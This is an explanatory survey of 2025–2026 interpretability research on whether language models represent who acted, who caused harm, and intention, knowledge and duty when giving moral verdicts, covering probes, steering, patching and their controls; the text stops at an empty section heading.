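# Internal representations of action, causation and harm behind language models' moral verdicts

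## What would show that a model evaluates the act and does not just match text?

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and further training to follow instructions makes it an assistant. People ask it moral questions, such as whether an act was wrong, who is to blame, or whether one person may die so that five live. Its answers mostly sound considered, but it is hard to tell whether anything like consideration produces them, because different processes can lead to the same answer. Interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a model while it runs, can help investigate this. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used it to search for traces of who acted, what that person intended and who was harmed, and then altered those traces to see whether the verdict changed.

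### One death, two verdicts

Take two short stories that end in the same death. In one, Mara stirs poison into Tom's tea and Tom dies. In the other, Tom has swallowed the same poison by accident, and Mara, who has the antidote in her bag, leaves it there until Tom is dead. She wants him dead in both. Suppose a model rates her conduct 9 out of 10 for wrongness in the poisoning story and 6 in the antidote story. Plenty of people would rank them that way too. (A milder judgment of allowing harm than of doing equal harm is one form of omission bias, which *OMIT the Action* (2026) sets out to measure in language models.)

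The model could have arrived at 9 and 6 in three ways. It could be using act-based evaluation, where the verdict depends on what Mara did, caused, knew or intended, even when the outcome stays the same. It could be using outcome-based evaluation, where only the results matter. Or it could be matching text, so that the verdict follows the phrasing whatever the situation. "Stirs poison into his tea" resembles many sentences that come with words like "murder", while "leaves it there" resembles very few.

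Tom dies either way, but outcome weighing could still explain why a model judges the two cases differently. The model may infer results that the story leaves out, such as a more painful death or a poisoner who will do it again, and so treat the outcomes as unequal. To separate the explanations, an experimenter has to change the wording, the agent and the outcome one at a time.

| Change to the stories | Act-based evaluation | Outcome-based evaluation | Text matching |
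|---|---|---|---|
| Wording: retell the poisoning in mild words and the antidote story in harsh ones | The gap stays | No gap, once the text makes all results equal | The gap shrinks or reverses |
| Agent: Joan stirs in the poison while Mara sits by; the question is still about Mara | The verdict on Mara softens | No change, since Tom is just as dead | Little change, since the words are nearly the same |
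| Outcome: a doctor saves Tom in both stories | Both verdicts may soften, but the gap stays | Both verdicts turn mild | Little change while "poison" stays in the text |

Changing the agent is the most informative test, because only act-based evaluation predicts that the verdict on Mara will change. But a slightly more sophisticated text matcher could pass by tracking which name stands next to "stirs", so the grammar has to vary as well. A model could also combine all three approaches to some degree.

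Verdicts on the usual dilemmas rarely show whether a model evaluates the act or just matches text. In the classic trolley case, a runaway trolley heads for five workers, and a lever would divert it to a side track where one worker stands. All five models in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) permit pulling the lever, but a model that only counted deaths would do the same. Counting deaths can't explain why the models in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) distinguish the lever from the footbridge case, where saving the five means pushing someone. The paper's explanation is that the models have learned how human cultures describe the moral importance of personal force, and that safety training may have reinforced this. That explanation doesn't require the models to evaluate the act.

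In *CORDA* (2026), models let five patients die rather than kill one healthy patient, even when the prompt ranks values in an order that requires the killing. The proposed explanation is that safety training taught the models which outputs earn low rewards. If so, their refusal to kill is a kind of text matching applied to their own output and depends little on the patient.

In the main scenarios of *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), the option that follows the rule is almost always the less harmful one too, so choosing it could reflect either a preference for following the rule or a preference for avoiding harm. Another 264 scenarios separate the two because following the rule causes the harm. In these, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, switched directly from one option to the other 44 times after reasoning, and 42 of those switches were toward the rule. This is clear evidence against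 simple harm avoidance, but the model could still be matching text, because the scenario states the rule in words.

### What a hidden state is

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer works out two corrections and adds them on: an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block transforms each token's list on its own. Leaving out some rescaling, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update as

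new h = h + attention(h) + feed-forward(h + attention(h)).

The running total h at a given token after a given layer is called the hidden state, or residual stream. Each layer adds to it rather than replacing it, so information from an early layer can survive to the end. The model computes its answer from the last token's hidden state by giving every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The logit difference is the score for "wrong" minus the score for "permissible". It serves as a graded verdict that is positive when the model leans toward "wrong", and it can register shifts too small to change the printed answer.

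A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector along which points can move. Most of the work on moral verdicts assumes that some directions represent concepts, such as "this person caused it". Two dimensions are enough to show how the tools work. Suppose the hidden states at the end of two poisoning stories are (3, 1) and (5, 1), and those at the end of two antidote stories are (1, 2) and (1, 0).

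### Probes, directions, steering and patching

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a hidden state. The usual kind, logistic regression, multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and an offset b, and squeezes the sum s into a probability p:

s = w·h + b, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Training chooses w and b so that p is high for killings and low for the rest. With w = (2, −1) and b = −3, the poisoning story at (3, 1) gets s = 6 − 1 − 3 = 2, so p = 0.88. The antidote story at (1, 2) gets s = 2 − 2 − 3 = −3, so p = 0.05. The label is decodable if a probe recovers it better than chance. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) points out that the score depends only on the part of h that lies along w. Shifting the state at (3, 1) by (1, 2), to (4, 3), leaves s at 2, however much that shift might affect the model.

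A difference-of-means direction needs no training at all. One averages the hidden states of each group and subtracts:

v = mean(killing) − mean(letting die) = (4, 1) − (1, 1) = (3, 0).

Steering adds a multiple of such a vector while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. The rest of the toy model computes the logit difference as the first number minus the second. The antidote story at (1, 2) therefore starts at −1, "permissible". Steering with α = 1 moves it to (4, 2) and raises the logit difference to +2, "wrong". Ablation removes a direction by subtracting the part of h that lies along v. This moves the poisoning story from (3, 1) to (0, 1), and its logit difference falls from +2 to −1. Other versions of ablation set a component to zero or to its average value.

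Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, credits work from 2023 with establishing steering under the name of activation engineering. Tlaie (2024), in *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, sorted models' answers to classic dilemmas into eight ethical schools and reported steering one model toward different schools. This was early evidence that a steering vector can shift moral answers, but it did not show what the vector represents.

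Activation patching copies instead of adding. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs, which for Mara would go as follows. Run the poisoning story and store its hidden states. Run the antidote story and note the verdict. Then run the antidote story again, this time overwriting one hidden state, or part of one, with its stored counterpart. The recovery fraction measures how much of the difference in verdict came across, with LD for the logit difference:

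recovery = (LD patched − LD antidote) / (LD poisoning − LD antidote).

A recovery of 0 means the copy changed nothing, and 1 means it carried over the whole difference. In an example where each hidden state has three numbers, the poisoning story has (4, 1, 2) and the antidote story has (1, 1, 0). The logit difference is the sum of the three numbers minus 4, so the verdicts are +3 and −2. Copying only the first number from the poisoning story into the antidote story produces (4, 1, 0) and a verdict of +1. That is 3 of the 5 points between the original verdicts, so recovery is 0.6. Copying only the third number gives 0.4, and copying only the second gives 0 because it is 1 in both stories.

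That zero is instructive. The second number might encode that somebody died, and it contributes to both verdicts; setting it to zero would lower each by 1. Patching misses it because, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress, the method traces only what differs between the two prompts. Here that is a virtue. Tom dies in both stories, so whatever patching turns up between them, it is not the death. (An outcome that the model has read into one story and not the other could still get through.)

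### How each tool can mislead

The most common problem with probes is that they can pick up on vocabulary. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell malicious requests from harmless ones and got accuracies above 98% on new requests from the same datasets. Accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar datasets. One probe for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 99.4% to 0.4% on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, because it classified nearly all of them as harmless. On the original data, a classifier that only counted words and short word sequences came close to the probes, with accuracies between 84% and 100%.

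The group then rewrote the malicious requests to remove the harm but keep the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of these requests as malicious, classifying only 8% to 37% correctly. When the researchers paraphrased the same innocent content into other sentence patterns, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes had learned how the malicious requests were phrased, along with some alarming words. Similarly, a probe for killing that was trained only on examples of poisoning could be detecting the word "stirs".

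Two controls help test whether a probe detects more than wording. The first is a word-count baseline, a classifier given the text but not the model's hidden states, which the probe has to beat. The second is to hold out whole types of scenario, for example by training on poisonings and drownings and testing on abandoned climbers and untreated patients. Tsatsos applied both to harmful requests, with prompts that put the same alarming words to safe and unsafe uses ("How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"). Each probe was trained on seven groups of prompts and tested on the eighth, which contained both kinds. The probes' AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one, was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier. On a second collection the margin was as small as 0.03 for one model, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of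 prompts that sound harmful but are not. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

Shuffled labels guard against a different error, which is that a probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred stories. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) therefore also trained probes on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control. A probe that scores 0.90 on real labels and 0.85 on random ones has a selectivity of 0.05, so its accuracy is almost no evidence about the model. The gap was much larger on a two-way task in *Refit the Probe* (2026), where probes averaged between 0.498 and 0.502 on shuffled labels and reached at least 0.9997 on real ones. A probe that has only learned the word "poison" will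 still pass this control easily, because the word does correlate with the true labels.

For steering, the matching control is a random vector of the same length. In the two-number example, the real vector (3, 0) took the antidote story from −1 to +2. An arbitrary vector of the same length, (0, −3), moves the story to (1, −1), which also gives +2. A random vector is less likely to have the same effect in 4,096 dimensions, but a hard enough push in any direction can disturb a model. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a score of 65.87 on a set of maths problems with vectors for particular languages and 62.43 with random vectors of the same length, so only the 3.4-point difference can be attributed to the languages.

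### From weak evidence to strong

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort evidence about models using a three-level ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom level covers associations, the middle level covers the effects of interventions, and the top level covers counterfactuals about a single case. Evidence from one level does not justify claims about a higher one. They checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the methods supported, often because of a verb like "encodes". The ladder also gives an order for five findings about moral verdicts.

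The weakest evidence is that a probe can decode from the model's hidden states whether Mara killed someone or let them die. Hidden states also carry much information that doesn't affect the answer. A probe could probably decode whether the story mentions tea, but that wouldn't show that tea affects the model's verdict on Mara.

The evidence is stronger if the same probe also works on new wordings and new types of scenario, and does better than a word-count baseline. Text matching is then a poor explanation for the information in the hidden state. It may still explain the verdict well, because the hidden state can contain information that the model doesn't use in reaching its verdict.

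Showing that the model uses the feature requires intervention, so the next piece of evidence is that changing the feature changes the verdict. Joshi and colleagues caution that a steering vector that works establishes only a way to control behaviour. The vector may mix several concepts, be one of many with the same effect, or work through a shortcut that the model does not take without steering.

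Steering is also unreliable. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, made difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat and measured the shift in logit difference for each test question. Averaged over all the behaviours, the shift went the intended way, but it went the opposite way for about a third of the individual questions, and that share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Vectors for the same behaviour, made from training prompts in different formats, had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 (angles of about 86 and 31 degrees) yet steered about equally well, so it is hard to call any of them *the* direction for the behaviour. Steering worked best where the individual pairs of examples differed in a consistent direction, and Braun's thesis attributes the failures to behaviours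 that a single straight line approximates badly.

Results also carry over poorly between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families. One method it tested, the function vector, condenses worked examples of a task into a single vector that is meant to replace them. With default settings, the vector recovered 90% of five-example performance in only 20% of the combinations of model and task, and in 52% after a long search for better settings. These were word tasks such as antonyms and translation, and the method is unlikely to work better on moral questions. A study that reports an average shift in moral verdicts should therefore also report how many cases moved the wrong way. Because these methods are unreliable, a vector that leaves the verdict unchanged does not prove that the model lacks the concept.

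Ablation can also mislead, because disabling a component that plays a large role may have only a small effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over when a researcher disables the usual one and make up for perhaps 70% of the loss. *Refit the Probe* warns in its subtitle that removing a single direction "is not a necessity test".

Evidence is stronger still if a change moves this verdict and leaves other judgments where they were. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), models steered with a "pain" vector chose harmful buttons more often, but they named the harmful button whichever question the experimenters asked, so the result does not show a new preference for harm. Similarly, a vector that makes the model say "wrong" about Mara could make it say "wrong" about everything. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) points out that a component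 that moves a moral answer may respond to moral content, to normative judgment of every kind (a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut alike), or to a cue word in the prompt. Each possibility needs its own comparison, and a vector named after an ethical theory should also be compared with the vector for the rival theory.

The strongest evidence of the five would be that copying the feature from one matched case into the other moves the verdict toward that of the first case. If researchers copy the part of the hidden state that encodes "Mara caused this" from the poisoning story into the antidote story, the model's rating should rise from 6 to about 9. The model produced that state itself, which makes it much harder to object that the experimenter invented an unnatural intervention.

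The evidence from copying a hidden state depends partly on the layer. A late hidden state already contains the effects of everything before it. The model computes its answer from the final one, so copying that whole state transfers only the finished verdict and gives a recovery of 1 by construction. To show that the model evaluates the act, the copy must come from an earlier layer, and from a part that a separate test has linked to who did what.

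Wording could again explain the result, because the stories also differ in the word "stirs". Copying between many pairs of stories helps rule this out if the telling words vary or swap between the guilty and innocent versions. The direction of copying also matters. If a model answers "wrong" whenever it detects either a killing or the word "poison", copying either signal into an innocent story changes the verdict, but disabling one of them in a guilty story does nothing, because the other still fires. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend knowing which experiment one has run, because restoring a verdict tests whether a component is sufficient, while breaking it tests whether the component is necessary. A recovery near 1 from the middle layers, in both directions, over pairs with no telltale words in common, would be very hard to explain by text matching.

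## Do language models represent who acted and who caused the outcome?

To evaluate a fatal poisoning, a model has to keep track of who acted, who suffered, and how the act led to the death. "Mara poisoned Tom" and "Tom poisoned Mara" contain the same words, so a model that stored only the words would have no basis for blaming one person rather than the other. Linguists call the one who acts the agent and the one acted upon the patient. A model has to work out these roles from the grammar, because the agent doesn't always come first, as in "Tom was poisoned by Mara".

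### Sentences that could run either way

Denning, Guo and colleagues (*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, 2025) tested whether models represent who acted and who was acted on, using reversible sentences such as "the tiger punched the panther". Either animal could plausibly punch the other, so the roles can't be guessed from the animals alone. The passive version, "the panther was punched by the tiger", describes the same event with different grammar, while the swapped version, "the panther punched the tiger", keeps the grammar but reverses the roles. If hidden states mainly reflected who did what, the original sentence's hidden states should be closer to the passive version's than to the swapped version's.

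The group made such variants of 94 sentences and ran them through four models: BERT and GPT-2, each with just over 0.1 billion parameters, Llama 2 with 7 billion, and Persimmon with 8 billion. They took one hidden state per sentence, at the final full stop or, in BERT, at a special summary token, and measured the angle between these states. In all four models, the original was closer to the swapped version than to the passive one. When 117 people rated the same kinds of pairs, they judged the passive version, which describes the same event, to be more similar to the original.

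This shows that syntax outweighs roles in the hidden state as a whole, but a model could still encode roles in a few of the state's 4,096 numbers, which would barely change the overall angle. A second experiment tested for this using 1,200 sentences about giving in 12 constructions, from "the man gave the milk to the woman" to "it was the woman who was given the milk by the man". The researchers trained a linear classifier to predict, from the difference between two sentences' hidden states, whether the same person did the giving in both. They trained it on ten constructions and tested it on the other two. Accuracy was mostly below 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged about 0.63, but its accuracy ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which constructions they held out.

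The task may have understated how much information about roles is represented. Suppose one direction recorded whether the man was the giver. Two sentences with matching roles would differ by zero along it, while two with opposite roles would differ by a positive or negative amount, depending on which came first. No single cut-off could then separate matching pairs from opposite ones. Classifying directly whether the man is the giver is an easier task for a probe.

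Attention heads gave a much clearer result. Each head in an attention block assigns weights that set how much every token draws on the others. Denning and colleagues gave a classifier the weights between the content words of each sentence. The classifier reached 0.79 with the best of BERT's 144 heads, and stayed between 0.78 and 0.80 however much the grammar of the two sentences differed. In that head, the verb and the object both put more weight on the giver than on the receiver. The test covered only BERT because it needed a model whose words can attend to later words. The group did not disable the head to see whether BERT's predictions changed, so the finding shows only that roles can be decoded from it.

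### Roles in newer models

All four models in that study are small or old, and were trained only to predict words. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested the larger and more recent Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and instruction-tuned Gemma-3-27B-IT. After a sentence such as "The lawyer was treated by the doctor", they asked "Who treated someone?" The models named the right person 79%, 88% and 99% of the time, respectively. A probe that read only the hidden state at the end of the sentence classified the doctor as agent or patient (the one acted on) correctly for 97.5% to 98.9% of sentences. Word order and construction varied independently of role, so neither can explain the probe's accuracy.

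That accuracy holds only for pairs of people that the probe has already seen. When the researchers trained it on some pairs, such as doctors and nurses, and tested it on another, such as drivers and passengers, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 28%, well below chance. They attribute this to the probing set-up, because every part of the hidden state they tried showed the same reversal. At the noun, accuracy on new pairs was above chance but weak, at 59% to 64%. So there is strong evidence that these models represent "the doctor did it", but much weaker evidence that they have a general direction meaning "this one did it". A probe trained on stories about Mara and Tom could also fail on stories about other people.

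Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles by steering. In Gemma-3-12B, adding their role vector at a noun raised the log-odds that the model would name that noun as the agent by 0.94, subtracting it lowered them by 0.99, and a random vector had almost no effect. However, a vector that only made the model more likely to say a noun such as "doctor" would produce the same shifts. If steering changed the role itself, it should narrow the log-odds gap between sentences where the doctor acts and sentences where the doctor is acted upon. The role vector affected this gap no more than a vector for somebody who wasn't in the sentence. The edits may have been too weak, since a separate check that swapped one noun for another inside the hidden state also failed on all three models.

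Their best evidence that a model uses role information comes from ablation. They removed ten directions, each linked to a vocabulary word, from the hidden state at the noun. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy on who acted fell from 99% to 74%, while accuracy on a control question about the same people's professions stayed at 92%. Removing ten random directions, or removing the word-linked directions at the end of the sentence instead, caused almost no damage specific to roles. The other two models showed no role-specific damage.

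Larger models may also have no single component for agents. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four very small models, the largest with 57 million parameters outside its word embeddings, and found neurons that respond selectively to agents. They disabled those neurons and then trained each model to answer questions about roles. Scores on questions about agents fell by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smallest models but rose by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two larger ones. Each result comes from a single training run, but the effect also changed sign in GPT-2 and in another family of small models.

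### What a probe at the end of the prompt can miss

For these reasons, a probe that reads one hidden state at the end of a prompt is hard to interpret, whether it fails or succeeds. If the prompt stops at the last full stop of Mara's story, the hidden state there doesn't yet need to encode who did the poisoning. The model can keep that information at "Mara" and "stirs" and retrieve it when a question arrives. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) traces this kind of retrieval in tasks where a model has to recall which things in a text go together. The information is stored at the tokens for those things and reaches the last token through the word that the question asks about. When the researchers blocked the routes out of that word, accuracy fell from 98% to 6%. A probe that finds no agent at the end of a story is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost track of the agent.

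If the prompt ends with "Did Mara act wrongly?", the activations at the last token gather the information the model needs to answer. A probe applied there for "Mara did it" may work well only because it detects the verdict, since in most stories the person who did it is also the person in the wrong. To separate the two, the training stories need to include guilty bystanders and innocent agents, and the probe should be applied to the names and the verb as well as the last token.

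### Causing, enabling and allowing

A model can't work out who caused the death from the agent of each verb alone. In the antidote story, Mara is the agent of "leaves" and the antidote is its object, but nothing in the grammar connects her to Tom's death. That connection depends on what the poison was doing and what the antidote would have done.

*Guided Generation of Cause and Effect* (2021) cites a theory from cognitive psychology that sorts causal meanings into causing, enabling and preventing. Allowing can be added as the failure to prevent. In the poisoning story, Mara causes Tom's death, because he would have lived if left alone. Joan enables it if she sells Mara the poison, because she makes the killing possible but leaves it to someone else. In the antidote story, Mara allows it, because the poison is already at work. In all three cases Tom would have lived if the woman had acted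 differently (assuming Mara had no other supplier), so asking whether he would have died anyway isn't enough to distinguish them. A model also needs to represent whether the threat was already under way and who started it.

A model could instead rely on the verb to distinguish killing from letting die, since "kill" and "let die" already contain the distinction. Verbs do affect which causes models give. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) had chatbots complete "Gary scared Anna because..." and "Gary feared Anna because...". People tend to explain the scaring by something about Gary and the fearing by something about Anna, and the models did too. For Vicuna, an open chatbot, changing the verb raised the share of completions about a given person from 1% to 89%. Matching people's use of these verbs doesn't require knowing what happened between Gary and Anna.

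Stories from psychology experiments are a harder test, because small changes to the facts can alter people's verdicts. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, collected 144 stories about causation and 62 moral dilemmas from 24 papers and asked 25 people about each. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy climbs on without permission, and the horse breaks under their combined weight. People tend to say that Billy caused it, even though both children's weight was needed. They also tend to pick someone who acted over someone who failed to act. Human judgments of causation therefore already include some blame, so a model that copied them would not be basing its moral verdict on a neutral judgment of causation.

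The models of the time matched people poorly. GPT-4 did best when the possible answers were "yes", "no" and "ambiguous", agreeing with people on 43% of the causal stories and 42% of the moral ones. People find harm more acceptable as a side effect than as a means to an end, but no model showed a clear preference either way. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared people's objection to using personal force. Nie and colleagues also gave an earlier model a few examples and asked it to label the factors in the stories, such as whether an event was an action or an omission. On the causal stories, its labels were right 85.5% of the time but its verdicts agreed with people's only 38% of the time, so it could identify the factors that mattered to people but didn't give them the same weight.

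Two years later, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) reported 45% accuracy for Gemini 2.0 Flash on a similar set of causal questions. The model was wrong on 10 of 48 questions where most people answer "yes", 24 of 49 where most answer "no", and 44 of 45 where people are split. It attributed causation too readily. That would matter for Mara, because a model that treats everyone near a death as a cause of it has no way to distinguish killing from letting die. Gemini 2.0 Flash is now an old model, though, and current ones may do better.

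### Looking for causation inside the model

Studies of how models represent causation internally have mostly examined something other than a person's responsibility. *For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026) studied connectives. Models had to choose "able" or "unable" in sentences like "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam", where replacing "so" with "yet" reverses the answer. The study also included verbs that reverse the pattern ("She breaks rules, so she was unable to join the team"), which prevents a model from simply pairing "so" with "able". In Llama-3-8B, patching the hidden state at "so" or "yet" changed the answer in the early and middle layers, while patching at the last token began to change it around layer 15 of 32. This is evidence that a causal word affects the answer through the middle of the model, but "so" marks how two clauses relate and does not identify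 who is responsible.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested models on whether one thing causes another in general. Its 80 questions described worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. In all eight models, a probe recovered at least 96.9% of the answers supported by the prompts, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time. A model could likewise represent that Mara did not cause a death and still blame her, because people in such stories are usually to blame.

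Editing Qwen2.5-7B's hidden state to change its answers had mixed results. Pushing the state along the probe's causal direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Replacing the whole last-token state with one from a matched question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. But Ding and Zhang made this replacement at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, where the state may contain little more than the model's "yes" or "no" answer.

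A causal direction might also depend on the vocabulary of the stories used to find it. In *Vernier*, Yu (2026) replaced words like "husband" and "alarm" in causal puzzles with placeholders like X2 and X3. The numbers, the causal structure and the correct answers stayed the same, but the models' answers changed, and no single steering direction removed the difference.

Work on blame is closer to Mara's case but leaves out the causal link. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) note that responsibility presupposes causality. They probe for five ingredients, including intention, foreknowledge and obligation, but not for whether the person's conduct contributed to the outcome.

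No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have isolated a direction for "this person caused the death", or for killing as opposed to letting die. This is a serious gap because a model could represent that Mara wanted Tom dead and that Tom died without representing any connection between the two. Its verdict on Mara would then be just as harsh if lightning had killed Tom. Probes for intention and harm could both succeed on such a model, even though its verdict would not depend on what she did.

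Researchers could test whether a model's representation of causation affects its moral verdict by using stories that share the verb, the agent, the motive and the death. For example, Mara wants Tom dead and turns off a pump that she believes is supplying his oxygen, and he dies. In one version, she is right about the pump. In the other, the pump had already given him a fatal dose of poison, so turning it off made no difference. If copying the model's hidden state at "turns off" from the oxygen version into the poison version made it blame Mara more for the death, neither the verb nor her intention could explain the increase.

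## Do models represent intention, knowledge and duty, and do these move their blame?

Suppose someone has filled the sugar bowl with poison, and Mara stirs a spoonful into Tom's tea. She and the poisoner both cause his death, but hardly anyone would call her a murderer. People would ask whether she could have noticed and whether it was her job to check. A model that evaluates acts therefore needs to represent more than who caused what. Yu and colleagues looked for five further facts about a person in models' hidden states, then steered along the directions they found to see whether the models' verdicts changed. To their knowledge, nobody had probed models for these facts before.

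### Responsibility and blame

The five facts come from attribution theory, the study in social psychology of how people explain events and each other's conduct. In 1985 the psychologist Kelly Shaver described blame as the outcome of a process in which people respond to a harmful event by judging causality, then personal responsibility, then possible mitigation. Bernard Weiner proposed a similar sequence ten years later. *Attributions for Serious Illness* (Mantler, Schellenberg and Page, 2003) summarises the steps. People first ask whether someone had control over the outcome, then whether that person must answer for it, which depends on knowledge, intention and freedom from coercion. They then consider excuses and justifications, which affect blame. For example, a woman who kills her sleeping husband is almost certainly responsible for his death, but observers may not blame her at all once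 they learn that he had abused her and her children.

Mantler and colleagues asked 222 students about a man who had AIDS or lung cancer. The students rated his control over the illness at 14.7 on average, his responsibility at 12.8 and his blame at 10.3, on scales from 4 to 28. This descending order fits the theory that each judgment requires the one before it.

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) proposes that once observers believe a person caused a bad event, they ask whether it was intentional. If it was, blame depends on the person's reasons. If it wasn't, blame depends on whether the person had a duty to prevent the event and could have done so, which includes being able to foresee it. Duty is therefore relevant to Mara with the sugar bowl but not to Mara the poisoner, because observers don't ask whether someone who killed intentionally had a duty to prevent the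 death. The model leaves out responsibility, a concept Malle and colleagues call "hopelessly equivocal" because researchers have used it to mean causing an event, having a duty and deserving blame.

### One injury, three people

Yu and colleagues ask about responsibility and blame separately. They also label each person on five dimensions, which the innocent version of Mara illustrates:

| Dimension | What the label records | Mara with the sugar bowl |
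|---|---|---|
| Intention | The person performed the act deliberately | Yes, she meant to stir in a spoonful |
| Voluntariness | The person acted free of coercion, orders or pressure | Yes |
| Foreknowledge | The person knew the outcome could follow, or should have foreseen it | No, unless something should have warned her |
| Controllability | The person had the practical means to prevent the outcome | Yes, she could have served the tea plain |
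| Obligation | The person had a duty to prevent the outcome | Perhaps, if she was Tom's nurse |

One of their stories concerns an artillery exercise. A general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings and leaves the choice to a platoon leader. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning inside building A. The platoon leader knows and chooses A anyway. The soldier who carries out the order also knows, and the strike injures the workers. The model has to rate each person's responsibility and blame as "high", "medium", "low" or "no".

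Outcome-based evaluation judges the general, the platoon leader and the soldier the same, because they share one outcome. The verb doesn't do much to distinguish the general from the platoon leader either, since both order a strike. Those two differ in what they knew, while the platoon leader and the soldier differ in how free they were. Mao and Gratch (2012), in *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions*, explain that in the theories of Shaver and Weiner, coercion shifts some or all of the responsibility from the person who acts to whoever limits their choice. If a captain's order leaves two riflemen no way to spare a prisoner, the captain is responsible for the death. In the artillery story, responsibility should pass from the soldier to the platoon leader and mostly stop there, because the general knew nothing about the workers.

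The researchers wrote 472 such stories in eight settings, including traffic accidents, food allergies and military strikes. They added 864 everyday conflicts rewritten from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. All the stories exist in Chinese and English. Two social psychologists, who didn't see the dimension labels, independently judged 8,800 questions and agreed on 86.8% of them. The benchmark includes only the 7,639 questions on which they agreed, so it probably underrepresents hard cases. The psychologists did treat responsibility and blame differently. For the researchers' own stories, they answered "no" to 25.3% of the blame questions but only 7.7% of the responsibility questions.

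Among the 32 models tested, Grok-4.3 from xAI came closest to the experts, choosing their label for 58% of questions. Rank correlation is more telling, because it measures whether a model puts the people within a story in the same order as the experts did, and a verdict based on the outcome alone can't order them. On blame, Grok-4.3's average correlation was 0.70, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Yu and colleagues looked inside five smaller models, whose correlations on blame were 0.51 for Qwen3-4B, 0.46 for Qwen3-8B, 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and 0.01 for Llama-3.2-1B. The last two hardly distinguish between the people in a story.

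The five dimensions may not be enough to determine how much blame someone deserves. Yu and colleagues wrote a rule that combined the correct values of all five as attribution theory suggests, but it matched the experts' blame label on only 46.9% of questions. Either the rule combines the dimensions badly or the experts' labels also depended on something else.

### Reading the dimensions

In the main experiment, each model reasoned in writing before it answered. The researchers then trained a separate probe for each dimension at every layer, using the hidden state from which the model predicts its answer word. For the written stories, they trained on seven settings and tested on the eighth. For the Reddit stories, they used random splits. The reported scores pool both kinds of story, so they only partly measure accuracy on unfamiliar settings.

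Intention and obligation were the easiest to decode. Probes for them approached 90% accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen models, compared with 50% for guessing. Foreknowledge was harder to decode, especially in the two smallest models, and results for voluntariness and controllability varied by model. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50%.

To control for vocabulary, the probes were compared with a classifier that received counts of short character strings from the story. The probes beat it at most layers in the three larger models, but not consistently in Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, where text matching remains a plausible explanation for their results. Even in the larger models, the comparison gives the probes an unfair advantage. The classifier received only the story, apparently without the question that names the person, so it could not have distinguished the general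 from the soldier. It also didn't receive the model's written reasoning. If a model has just written that the platoon leader knew about the workers, its hidden state may reflect that sentence, and a probe for foreknowledge could succeed by detecting it.

To check this, Yu and colleagues trained probes on the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated any text. Accuracy averaged over all models, dimensions and layers was 73.8% there and 71.1% at the answer, so the information is present before any written reasoning. The later position helped with several dimensions only in Qwen3-8B. But the model has already processed the question by the last prompt token, so the probes could still be detecting the beginnings of a verdict.

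### Duty or rank?

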